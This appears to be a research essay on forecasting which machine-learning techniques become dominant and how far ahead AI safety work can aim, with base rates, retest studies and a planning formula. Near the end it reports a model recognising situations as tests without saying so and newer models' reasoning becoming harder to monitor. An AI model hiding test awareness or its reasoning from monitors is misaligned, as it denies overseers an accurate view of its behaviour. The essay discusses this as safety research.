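The websites Metaculus and Manifold have collected probabilities for the wager. Metaculus combines the probabilities that forecasters state. The users will_aldred and elifland wrote its version of the question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art* (2024), which likewise concerns most language benchmarks. On Manifold, users trade shares for play money, and the price of a "yes" share serves as the probability. With two possible outcomes, a forecast of p has a Brier score of 2(1 − p)² if the answer is yes and 2p² if it is no.

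| Site and date | Probability of yes | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2024 | 72% | 0.157 | 1.037 |
| Manifold, August 2025 | 56% | 0.387 | 0.627 |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | 98% | 0.001 | 1.921 |
| Manifold, April 2026 | 64% | 0.259 | 0.819 |
| Even split | 50% | 0.500 | 0.500 |

If Frankle wins, Metaculus's 98% will have been a far better forecast than Manifold's 64%. Even Metaculus's 72% from 2024 will have beaten Manifold's price, which traders set a year and a half later. Under the Brier score, the forecast closer to the true probability does better in expectation. The midpoint between 64% and 98% is 81%, so 98% was the better forecast if Frankle's real chance of winning was above 81%. It probably was, since it would plausibly have taken both a hybrid in first place and a strict ruling against hybrids to push his chance lower.

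The fairest comparison is between forecasts from the same time. When Manifold was at 56%, Metaculus was probably at about 92% on nearly the same question.

Thin trading explains a lot of it. Manifold had 126 traders on the question in August 2025 and 129 the following April, and in between they traded only about 2,000 units of play money, the amount two new users get for free. Anyone who bought "yes" at 64% in April stood to make 56% by January, but hardly anyone bought. Metaculus had even fewer participants, with 13 forecasters in 2024 and 19 a year later, but forecasters there can update for free, while a stale price on Manifold doesn't change until someone spends play money to move it.

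Other questions on Manifold help to separate neglect from doubt about definitions. *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* had only 70 traders, but it had a clear rule that counted ties and anything still recognisable as a modified transformer. It stood at 97% in December 2025, though having a deadline only weeks away must have helped. On Metaculus, a nearer deadline did not go with a higher forecast. *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020), which concerned December 2025, stood at 94% a month before closing, slightly below the 98% for the 2027 question.

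However, a clear definition alone isn't enough. Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027* specifies which modifications are allowed, but its 63% probability in September 2025 came from ten traders and almost no money.

As a rough calculation, suppose a trader is 97% sure that the leading model will use at least some attention. She gives a 25% chance that this model is a hybrid, in line with hybrids' share of the largest catalogued models, and even odds that Frankle and Rush would then rule it out. Her probability falls to about 85%. Doubt about hybrids would then explain 12 of the 33 points between 97% and Manifold's 64%, leaving neglect to explain the other 21. Doubt about hybrids would explain the whole gap only if she thought the leading model was more likely than not to be a hybrid.

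Automated traders haven't fixed the problem. In May 2026, one posted on Manifold that a question about rivals to the transformer should be at 75%, when the price was about 28%. Its estimate depended on whether a new state-space model, Mamba-3, met the question's criteria. Its whole position was worth 94 units.

### Individual forecasts about the route to AGI

The wager is about language benchmarks. Forecasts about AGI are usually vaguer, but Paul Christiano made a careful one in his essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* (2016). He argued that people might plausibly build "prosaic" AGI, which would involve no fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. He sketched a large neural network coupled to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention, and trained with some variant of reinforcement learning.

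If AGI turns out to depend on a deep new insight, that would be only weak evidence against his forecast, because he called the prosaic route plausible, not certain. The forecast can't be scored yet, but it was an excellent description of the next ten years of frontier models. It came out seven months before the transformer paper, and a safety researcher who took it seriously would have spent the decade working on large networks trained by imitation and reinforcement learning, which is roughly what GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 are. She would not have learned from it how much of these models' ability would come from predicting text. The forecast also fits partly because he helped develop RLHF.

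The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was a prominent sceptic of neural networks in the 2000s. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that the popular networks of the time lacked the human ability to apply a rule to any value of a variable. One of his examples was a network that learns to copy binary numbers but is trained only on even ones, which end in 0. Given 1111, it outputs 1110, because each output unit learns separately and the last one was never trained to produce a 1.

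That result is correct for those networks. Many readers took from it the broader claim that neural networks will need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols before they can match human thought. An AGI without such machinery would refute this claim, so it can't be scored yet either, but the evidence has gone against it. Networks trained mainly on text now write programs and solve hard mathematical problems without a hand-built symbolic core. Marcus could fairly reply that many of them do better when they can run code. He might also point out that an attention layer can copy whatever is at one position to another, which is fairly close to the operation he said was missing.

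In 2022 Marcus proposed a bet to Elon Musk on whether, by the end of 2029, AI would pass at least three of five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and answering questions about a novel. The stake grew to $500,000. An article in Fortune (2022) dismissed the AI of the day as largely pattern recognition. The bet's terms are much easier to score than the book's argument, but they concern when AI will have certain abilities, so a win for either side wouldn't settle which approach was right.

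In January 2022, Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks were an early success in machine learning, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He argued that no text explains this. GPT-4 could answer such questions in 2023, so the forecast failed.

LeCun's more general claim has held up better, mainly because it is harder to test. *AI Horizon Scanning* (2024) reports his view that going beyond current language models would require new architectures that reason and plan ahead, rather than ones that "regurgitate reasoning". We can't yet judge the claim if "beyond" means AGI, but if it means much better reasoning, the claim was wrong within months. DeepSeek achieved that improvement by applying reinforcement learning to a model without changing its architecture.

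According to 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), Jerry Tworek was one of OpenAI's firmest believers in reinforcement learning and thought, after GPT-3 and GPT-4, that doing it at large scale was the last missing piece. In August 2026 he said that it had not led to AGI, and he is now working on new architectures. He was right that large-scale reinforcement learning was the next big piece, but whether it was the last is still open, and he may have given up on it too early. The account of his earlier belief was written after he changed his mind, so there is no dated statement to score.

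OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has bet in the other direction. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes him as predicting that somebody will find another architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on LSTMs. The bet has no deadline, so he can't lose it. If it had a deadline and an agreed measure of improvement, such as compute-equivalent gain, it would be among the most useful forecasts a safety researcher could have.

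### Which forecasts people remember

These examples don't give a reliable success rate for forecasts. People still cite Christiano's essay because it aged well and LeCun's remark about the table because it aged badly. Hundreds of researchers must have said something in 2016 about the route to AGI, and nearly all of it has been forgotten, including remarks that were mildly wrong or too dull to quote.

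Selective quotation can make forecasters look much more accurate than they were. Suppose that in 2010, 200 researchers each picked one of ten approaches at random, and 20 of them were right. If later writers quote all 20, plus the ten most embarrassing failures, someone who collects those quotations will find that 67% of the forecasters were right, when the true figure is 10%. If the writers favor failures instead, and quote five successes and 45 failures, the collection will show the true 10%, but only by luck.

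A fair sample has to start from a list of people or documents chosen without looking at what they predicted, such as every invited speaker at a large machine learning conference between 2005 and 2015, or every grant application to one funder. Researchers would extract every statement in the material that favours an approach, including unremarkable ones. Before checking any outcomes, they would write down what would count for and against each statement. Ideally, other people would then score the statements without seeing the forecasters' names. The published count would include statements that nobody could score, so that readers could distinguish a field in which 80% of forecasts are untestable from one in which 80% are wrong.

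If guessing is right 10% of the time and experts are right 20% of the time, it takes about 86 independent, scorable forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If only one statement in five is scorable, that means finding about 430 statements. The real number would be higher because researchers at the same conference read the same papers and copy each other's opinions, so their forecasts aren't independent.

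Asking people directly avoids the search through old documents. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) did this with machine learning researchers, and it keeps every answer, however well it holds up later. The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller moved from about 2049 in the 2016 survey to about 2035 in the 2019 one. Those questions were about when AI would reach milestones, but the same method would work for techniques. A survey asking a few hundred researchers today for probabilities on the architecture, training objective and optimizer of the leading open-weight models of 2031 would be cheap to run, and almost all the answers could be scored.

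## What the cases share, and base rates that count the failures

Until somebody runs such a survey, a safety researcher has to judge a new technique mostly by how earlier ones fared. The table below dates mixture of experts from the 2017 sparse version, and gives two dates where people could reasonably disagree about when a technique was first demonstrated.

| Technique | First appearance | First demonstration | Dominant | Lead time from first appearance | Lead time from first demonstration |
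|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks (image recognition) | 1989 | 1998 or 2012 | 2013 | 24 years | 15 years or 1 |
| Transformer (language) | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years | 2 years |
| Sparse mixture of experts | 2017 | 2017 | 2025 | 8 years | 8 years |
| RLHF | 2017 | 2020 or 2022 | 2023 | 6 years | 3 years or 1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 3 years | 1 year |
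| **Average** | | | | **8.6 years** | **5.8 years or 2.6** |

Based on the later demonstration dates, the time from first appearance to demonstration was 23 years for convolutional networks, five for RLHF, two for checkable answers and zero for the other two techniques, with no clear pattern. Four of the five techniques then spread within two years. The exception was mixture of experts, which succeeded at once but took eight years to spread.

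The waits seem short partly because of how people date breakthroughs. A result tends to become famous because developers adopted its technique soon afterward. Convolutional networks beat every other method at reading digits in 1998, and RLHF improved summaries in 2020, but few developers switched to them then, so people remember AlexNet and InstructGPT. Using the earlier dates more than doubles the average wait after demonstration. A researcher who sees a convincing result today can't tell whether developers will switch soon, as they did after AlexNet in 2012, or only years later, as they did after the 1998 digit results.

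### What held techniques back

Before 2017, several groups had tried to run only part of a network on each input, without much success. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) blamed hardware for much of this. GPUs are much faster at arithmetic than at branching, and they work efficiently only on large batches of examples. If a network sends each of 1,024 examples to 4 of its 4,096 subnetworks, called experts, each expert receives one example on average. Earlier groups had also used at most 600,000 images, probably too few to train such large networks.

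Shazeer and colleagues got around the batch problem by pooling examples from many GPUs. Their large model that used the least computation narrowly beat the best published result on a language-modelling test for the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the computation. Most developers still took years to adopt the technique.

The size of the gain matters too. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the individual refinements they tested cut compute by less than a factor of two. A laboratory with a working system can postpone a small refinement for years, but the transformer would have been much harder to ignore.

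Commercial demand probably helped RLHF and reasoning models spread, while secrecy hides how long OpenAI had been working on o1. Compute budgets, demand and secrecy have all increased together since 2022, so five cases aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

### Four papers from 2017

Every technique in the table became dominant, so the table is a poor guide to predicting which new techniques will. A fairer method would be to pick a year and follow its papers forward. In 2017, for example, sparse mixture of experts appeared in January, the transformer and the deep learning version of RLHF in June, and capsule networks in October.

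*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) proposed a network designed to represent how parts make up a whole. A capsule is a group of units that stands for an object or a part of one. It outputs a vector whose length gives the probability that the object or part is present, and whose direction describes properties such as position and tilt. If one capsule detects a nose and another a mouth, each predicts the face's position and tilt. When the predictions agree, the network strengthens both capsules' connections to the face capsule. An upside-down mouth would produce a conflicting prediction. In theory, such a network could recognise an object from a new angle without thousands of examples of that angle.

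In its first tests, the capsule network misclassified 0.25% of images in a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. It also did better on pairs of overlapping digits, with 5.2% errors against 8.1%, and on digits distorted in ways that neither network had trained on, where it got 79% right against 66%. It did less well on small colour photographs. Seven capsule networks working together had an error rate of 10.6%, about the same as convolutional networks had when researchers first tried them on those photographs.

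A well-informed observer in late 2017 could easily have thought capsules more promising than RLHF, which had taught a simulated robot to do backflips. Geoffrey Hinton, who was working on capsules, had co-written the AlexNet paper. There was also a theoretical argument that convolutional networks handle new viewpoints inefficiently, and convolutional networks, like capsules, had started with digits. AIwire's *AI's Cool New Thing* (2017) reported excitement about capsules and hope that they would radically cut the data and computing power needed for training. Sabour and colleagues more cautiously compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech around 2000, which had good theory behind them but still needed many small insights.

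Capsules never caught up. In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) noted that the best capsule variant labelled 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 90% for the best convolutional networks and transformers. They experimented with 121 architectures and found that the capsules weren't assembling parts into wholes. In one five-layer network, a typical capsule in the second or third layer could send its output to 16 capsules in the next layer, but in effect it used fewer than two, almost regardless of the image. Only about six of the 16 capsules in the fourth layer were active at all. Yet this network read distorted digits with 99.2% accuracy, which hid the failure of its central idea.

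Another explanation is hardware, as Hooker proposed for convolutional networks. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019) argues that engineers keep optimizing systems for five-year-old benchmarks, which makes new ideas harder to try. For example, *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) reports that Barham and Isard found existing chips and software ran the basic operations on capsules badly. This could explain why nobody trained a huge capsule network, but not why small ones failed to route parts to wholes.

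| Technique from 2017 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transformer | Dominant after 2 years |
| RLHF | Dominant after 6 years |
| Sparse mixture of experts | Dominant after 8 years |
| Capsule networks | Not dominant after 9 years |

A success rate of three in four is far too optimistic, since three of these papers are on the list because their techniques became dominant. Capsules are there as a famous failure, and most failures aren't famous. If 60 other techniques from 2017 had equally promising first results and none became dominant, the rate would be 3 in 64, or about 5%.

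### Retesting changes to the transformer

Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, came closer to a fair sample. They wanted to know why developers had adopted so few of the changes researchers had proposed in the transformer's first three years. They rebuilt a wide range of those changes in the same software and compared each version with a standard transformer of 223 million parameters, nearly always keeping either the parameter count or the amount of arithmetic about the same. They trained each version on around 34 billion tokens of web text with mostly identical settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarizing and answering questions. They also separately trained each version to translate English into German.

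Their main results cover 51 variants, of which 15 (29%) had a lower final loss than the standard transformer. Some of those improvements were tiny. In shorter repeat runs, the standard model's loss varied by about 0.005, so a gain of 0.004 means very little. Ten variants (20%) improved the loss by more than 0.015. Five of the ten were versions of one idea, gated linear units, and another made training more than a third slower.

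Narang and colleagues considered several explanations. Their software was unlikely to be the problem, since it had already produced leading results. They asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code, and all six who replied said it was correct. They also tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on the first attempt, and neither matched the standard model. They concluded that improvements often depend on the software and tasks a technique's inventors happened to use.

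Two objections seem reasonable. A network of 223 million parameters is too small to show a gain that appears only at scale. And several of the winners had been invented in the same software that the retest used, as Narang and colleagues pointed out. Noam Shazeer, one of the retest's researchers, had also worked on many of those winners. But the results forecast later practice well. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture of experts were among the ten clear improvements in 2021, and DeepSeek-V4 used all three in 2026.

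Tencent researchers repeated the exercise in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They tested 19 modifications, most of them published after the earlier study, in models with 1.2 billion parameters, and judged each by its average score on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading. They also trained the standard model three times from different random starting points to measure how much its score varied by chance.

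Testing many ideas at once makes false positives likely. If 19 useless modifications each have a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19. Only two modifications passed, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 percentage points. All three attempts to train the second at 3 billion parameters then failed, leaving one success in 19. Five of the 19 were significantly worse than the standard model. One of these, sigmoid attention, had a loss only 2.4% higher but scored 16 points lower on the tests, so loss alone can be a poor predictor of test performance.

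A retest can also reject something that developers use. Hyper-connections lowered the score by two points in the smaller model and made training collapse in the larger one. Yet DeepSeek-V4, released a month before Zhao and colleagues' paper, contains a constrained version. Zhao and colleagues tested a simplified version and acknowledged that the inventors had reported benefits in a far larger model. A safety researcher who trusted the retest would have been right about the instability, which DeepSeek also found, but would have dismissed a technique used in a leading model.

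### Techniques that haven't finished

Capsule networks may still recover. Nine years after LeCun's group first trained convolutional networks with backpropagation, those networks could read digits but had little influence on researchers who worked with photographs. Statisticians call a lead time like that of capsules censored, because we know only that it exceeds nine years, and capsules may never become dominant.

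Many current techniques are in the same position. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) reviewed 59 model releases from 14 model families and found that attention designs were still diversifying and hybrids were becoming more common. It is too early to call any of the competing designs a failure, a judgment that in mid-2023 would have wrongly included mixture of experts.

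The Kaplan-Meier estimate is a way to count unfinished cases without calling them failures or throwing them away. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. For techniques, the formula is

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

where nᵢ is the number still waiting just before year i, dᵢ is the number that become dominant in that year, and the product covers every year up to t. S(t) is the estimated chance that a technique is still waiting after t years.

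In a hypothetical cohort of ten techniques published in the same year, three become dominant, after 3, 5 and 8 years. The other seven are still not dominant by year 9.

| Year | Still waiting just before | Become dominant | Chance of still waiting | Chance of dominance by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 10% |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 90% × 8/9 = 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 80% × 7/8 = 70% | 30% |

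Three of the ten techniques became dominant by year 8, after an average of 5.3 years. A researcher who picks one of the ten at random and expects it to be dominant after five years has a 20% chance of being right. If it is not dominant by then, its chance of becoming dominant by year 8 is one in eight.

Here the formula gives the same answer as counting three winners out of ten, because all the techniques are the same age. It becomes useful when ages differ. Suppose that two of the seven techniques that haven't become dominant are four years old. They are included in the count for year 3 but not for years 5 and 8, so the chance that a technique is still not dominant after year 8 is 9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6, or 64%, and the chance that it has become dominant is 36%. Treating the two young techniques as failures would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 38%. The method assumes that young techniques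 will do about as well as older ones did. That could be wrong if, for example, researchers now publish many more minor variations.

### Two questions, two base rates

The average time that winning techniques took to become dominant is useful to someone who already has strong reasons to think a technique will win and is deciding, for example, whether to finish studying it in two years or ten. Wissner-Gross's Edge essay gives an average of this kind, about 18 years. Someone choosing what to study needs to know how likely a new technique is to win, and an average of winners can't be used to estimate that. The three winners from 2017 took 2, 6 and 8 years, which also averages 5.3. The two cohorts share that average even though 75% of techniques succeeded in one and 30% in the other, and it would be the same if the rate were 1%.

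The retests give a better starting point for the second question.

| Group | What counts as success | Successes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous papers of 2017 | Dominance by year 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| Narang and colleagues' variants | Clearly lower loss when retested | 10 of 51 | 20% |
| Narang and colleagues' variants | Later standard in leading open-weight models | about 4 of 51 | 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues' modifications | Significant gain, and stable training at 3 billion parameters | 1 of 19 | 5% |

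The four in the third row are SwiGLU, RMSNorm and two versions of mixture of experts. Someone else might count five or six, or remove entries that only made the network deeper or shallower. A 5% to 10% chance of becoming standard seems a sensible first guess for a new modification with a published gain and no other evidence for it. A clear gain in an independent retest should raise that chance a lot, since about four of the ten variants that did well in 2021 became standard. But those ten are hardly independent, and the retest may have encouraged developers to adopt them.

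These figures cover modifications to an existing architecture. Entirely new architectures and training objectives may do worse, but no comparable study has retested them.

The lead times rest on even less evidence. If three out of ten unrelated techniques succeed, a 95% confidence interval for the underlying chance of success runs from about 7% to 65%. For three out of four, it runs from 19% to 99%. The five cases in the first table are also related. Shazeer worked on both mixture of experts and the transformer. RLHF and learning from checkable answers both needed large language models before they were useful, and the second reused engineering from the first. All five relied on the growth of computing power. Together they probably provide about as much information as two or three independent cases. Without convolutional networks, the average time from first appearance to dominance falls from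 8.6 years to 4.8.

### Are lead times getting shorter?

Lead times look shorter for more recent techniques. The technique from 1989 took 24 years to become dominant, those from 2017 took two to eight, and the one from 2022 took three. But a technique from 2022 couldn't have taken eight years, because only four have passed since then.

Suppose that every year ten promising techniques appear, of which one becomes dominant after 2 years, one after 6, one after 15, and seven never do. In 2026, a historian comparing three of those years would find the following.

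| Published in | Waits completed by 2026 | Average wait of winners | Share dominant within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2, 6 and 15 years | 7.7 years | 10% |
| 2015 | 2 and 6 years | 4.0 years | 10% |
| 2022 | 2 years | 2.0 years | 10% |

The average falls by almost three quarters, although the techniques spread no faster than before. The real cohort of 2017 shows the same effect. In 2022 the transformer was the only technique in it that had become dominant, which had taken two years. By 2024 RLHF had raised the average to four years, and mixture of experts has since raised it to 5.3. If capsule networks became dominant in 2040, the average would be almost ten years.

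The proper test, in the last column of the table, gives every cohort the same number of years to succeed. It also requires a list of the failures in each cohort, which nobody has compiled. If the share of techniques that become dominant within four years had doubled from 5% to 10%, a study would need about 435 techniques from each of two cohorts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Some real shortening is still plausible, because training compute has been growing fast and developers can copy published code within weeks. Muon spread quickly, but that example has the same bias, because any optimizer published in December 2024 and used in a 2026 model must have spread quickly. The waits after first demonstration show no clear trend either, since they were about a year for both AlexNet in 2012 and o1 in 2024.

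## How many years ahead safety work can aim

A researcher who knew which techniques would become dominant still wouldn't know how much of her work would last. Developers might modify the technique she studied, and findings about a technique that was replaced might still apply to its successor. A simple formula combines these possibilities.

### The share of work that stays useful

Say that she studies one technique now and wants her results to apply to the frontier models of some later year. Let p be the chance that the technique she ought to study is already in print, and q the chance that she picks it if it is. Let r be the share of her work that stays useful if she picks correctly, and w the share that stays useful otherwise. Then

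expected useful share = pqr + (1 − pq)w

Take the invented values p = 0.8, q = 0.4, r = 0.5 and w = 0.1. She has a 32% chance of studying the right technique and a 68% chance of missing it, so the result is

0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.68 × 0.1 = 0.228

or about 23%. The table changes one value at a time.

| Quantity | Starting value | Useful share if halved | Useful share if doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the technique is in print (p) | 0.8 | 16% | 26% (p can't exceed 1) |
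| Chance of picking it (q) | 0.4 | 16% | 36% |
| Share that lasts after a right pick (r) | 0.5 | 15% | 39% |
| Share that lasts after a wrong pick (w) | 0.1 | 19% | 30% |

The share of work that lasts after a right pick (r) matters most here, with the chance of picking correctly (q) close behind. But we know much less about some of these values than others. Of the 51 variants that Narang and colleagues retested, about 8% later became standard, compared with about 40% of the ten clear winners. So q might be 0.4 for someone who waits for an independent retest and 0.08 for someone who trusts published gains. At 0.08, the useful share falls to 13%, and the share that lasts after a wrong pick (w) matters most. Doubling w raises the useful share to 22%, while doubling r raises it only to 16%. With the other values unchanged, w matters most when q is below about 0.2. Anyone less sure of her pick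 than that should put more effort into choosing work that would stay useful if the pick were wrong.

We can see how the useful share changes with distance by taking p from the component ages of DeepSeek-V4 and keeping the other three values the same.

| Work starts | Specific versions in print | Useful share | Broader techniques in print | Useful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year before release | 80% | 23% | 100% | 26% |
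| 3 years before | 40% | 16% | 100% | 26% |
| 5 years before | 40% | 16% | 100% | 26% |
| 10 years before | 0% | 10% | 50% | 18% |

This overstates the useful share for longer projects, because picking the right technique is surely harder five years ahead than one. If q drops to 0.1 at five years, the useful share is 12% for a specific version and 14% for a broader technique, barely more than the 10% from a wrong pick. Work on a broad technique may also lose some of its usefulness over time, since a finding about attention in general doesn't cover whatever is new in the latest kind.

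As a planning estimate, one to three years ahead seems about right for safety work on a specific version, and perhaps five for work on a broad technique that already has a strong record. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because they come from one model and three invented numbers.

### What carried over from early safety work

Some early safety work is now old enough to compare with the formula. In the five years between RLHF's 2017 paper and InstructGPT, researchers changed almost everything around the central idea. Transformers replaced the small networks, and written answers replaced the video clips. But researchers kept the reward model trained on people's choices between two options, along with the formula used to model those choices. The method still worked with transformers because the same objective can train many architectures. For RLHF, r was probably well above 0.5.

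Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, is a better test case for picking the wrong technique. In 2019 Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata were studying InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), the convolutional network that won the 2014 ImageNet contest. They and their colleagues looked for circuits, which are small groups of connected units that do a recognisable job. One circuit combined detectors for windows and wheels into a detector for cars.

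By the formula's standards, these researchers had picked the wrong architecture, since language models were already switching to transformers. But in 2021 Elhage and colleagues set out to reverse-engineer transformers in the same way (quoted at length in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). They kept the goal and the idea of a circuit, but had to work out new mathematics for attention, which InceptionV1 doesn't have. The share of the earlier work that survived is hard to measure, but it seems to be far more than a tenth. If w were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the useful share in the first example would rise from 23% to 36%.

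One idea from the same work may have carried over when it shouldn't have. Some units in InceptionV1 seemed to respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few units uses the same ones for unrelated concepts. If that's right, studying units one at a time is nearly hopeless, and researchers first have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts. In 2023 Anthropic took this approach with a small language model, in which the typical unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

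Cammarata now thinks that he and others misread the evidence. In the original example, a car detector appeared to spread its signal across a set of dog detectors, as if to hide it there for later layers to recover. According to Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, no later layer recovers it. He attributes most of the mess in InceptionV1's late layers to flaws in its architecture. When he added ordinary improvements that engineers have since adopted, without changing the network's size or training data, 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, he estimated that roughly 90% had one main job. (He counted a unit's positive and negative outputs separately.)

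If Cammarata is right, a quirk of a 2014 image network helped lead language-model researchers to a harder method than they needed. The formula can represent this with a negative w. If w is −0.1, the useful share in the first example falls to 9%. Of these cases, this one is the closest to a clear failure, but it's still in dispute. Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis, and his percentages depend on how strongly a unit has to respond before the response counts.

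These cases suggest that w varies a great deal. A training objective or a way of studying networks can survive a change of architecture, but an explanation of one network's odd behaviour may not. The cases don't give a success rate, since people remember RLHF and circuits because they lasted.

### Ord's tenth and his four counterweights

Ord guessed in 2014 that specific research done immediately could have less than a tenth of the value it would have later. To compare this with the formula, suppose that a researcher who waits until she knows the design can make 90% of her work useful. The early researcher's 23% is about a quarter of that, so with these values, uncertainty about techniques is not enough to reduce the value of early work to a tenth.

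But Ord's guess also covered other ways early work can be wasted. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she has the right risk and a 70% chance that nobody else would have done the work, and that with better tools the work would have taken her 70% as long later. Multiplying a quarter by 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7 gives just under a tenth, so his guess doesn't require much pessimism about any one of these.

He also described four effects that favour an early start:

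- **Course setting.** If a field is heading in the wrong direction, finding out sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement.** Someone who learns a skill early has longer to use it, and the same goes for an organisation that becomes more efficient.
- **Growth.** Money can earn a return, and recruits can find more recruits. Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of labour later.
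- **Serial depth.** Some work has to happen in stages, as a builder has to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next.

He found it quite plausible that early work on growth or course setting could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. His figure for specific research was a tenth, so the two kinds of early work differ a hundredfold in value relative to the same work done later. He still saw a case for some early technical research, but mainly for its side effects, such as showing whether a risk is credible or making the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

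When Ord was writing, experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 26 years away. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gave his own median as 2038, then 12 years away. The two dates aren't strictly comparable, because his is for transformative AI. He defines this loosely as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He is also very unsure of the date, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

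That uncertainty led him to defend long projects. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of its value. If someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that accounting for the chance of AI arriving first would leave it the best option about half the time. He thinks people in the field probably underrate such projects. But he advises them to be less excited about approaches tailored to the specifics of today's world, because the core technology could change a lot by 2035.

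This combination fits the formula. For work aimed at a specific version five years ahead, the risk of finishing too late reduces the useful share from 16% to 13%. Uncertainty about the technique has already removed far more. A five-year project is reasonable if it doesn't depend on a particular attention mechanism.

### Wait, or start now?

One argument for waiting, or for keeping safety work general, is how much the tools improve. In May 2026 Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), which describes a method for translating a language model's internal activity into English. One copy of the model turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, a second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description, and training rewards both for accurate recovery. When Anthropic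 audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had identified a situation as a test without saying so. Nobody could have built this tool in 2019, because it needs a language model good enough to write the descriptions. Interpretability researchers in 2026 may accomplish more in an hour than they could in a week in 2019.

The counterargument is that some problems can't wait for better tools. For example, a problem might have five steps that each take a year and depend on the result of the step before. If a dangerous system will arrive in six years, a team that starts now finishes with a year to spare, but a team that waits three years to see the problem more clearly completes only three steps, however many people it hires. If a partial solution is useless, the second team gains nothing by waiting.

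The early team can make three years of progress while it waits to see which technique becomes dominant, provided that only the last two steps require knowledge of the future design. If the first steps require it too, the team could spend five years solving the wrong problem.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other counterweights. Examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. RLHF is some evidence for a longer sequence, since each project between the 2017 paper and InstructGPT built on the one before. But researchers spent part of that time waiting for better language models, and starting earlier wouldn't have produced those models any sooner.

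Early work can also help decide which technique wins. The safety researchers who developed RLHF may have done this, though others might have developed it later without them. If a researcher's own work raises q, the chance that she has picked the winner, from 0.4 to 0.6, the useful share given by the formula rises from 23% to 29%.

Ord has suggested using moral norms for the same purpose. In an interview with Wiblin in July 2026, he said that models writing out their reasoning in words people can read was an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage. He thought that research to make the reasoning unreadable in exchange for a meaningful gain in capability could be among the most harmful ever done, and that people might be persuaded not to want to do it. He cited the genetic engineering of humans as a precedent. Intellectuals in the early twentieth century expected everyone to do it once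 it was possible, but hardly anyone does.

Readable reasoning can decline without anyone deciding to end it. Lindsey (2026) noted in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A norm against a deliberate research programme might not prevent this kind of decline. Work on monitoring written reasoning may therefore lose some of its value only a couple of years after reasoning models became dominant.

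Rules can also influence techniques by accident. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and not cross a limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) described Anthropic's worry that such limits would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead, which has its own alignment problems. A safety researcher who expected the limits to take effect would have good reason to study reinforcement learning.

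The case for waiting seems strong for narrow work on one version of a technique, especially if the researcher has no influence over its adoption. It's much weaker for the early steps of a problem that will take a long time to solve, or for a researcher who can affect what developers build.

### Is the horizon getting shorter?

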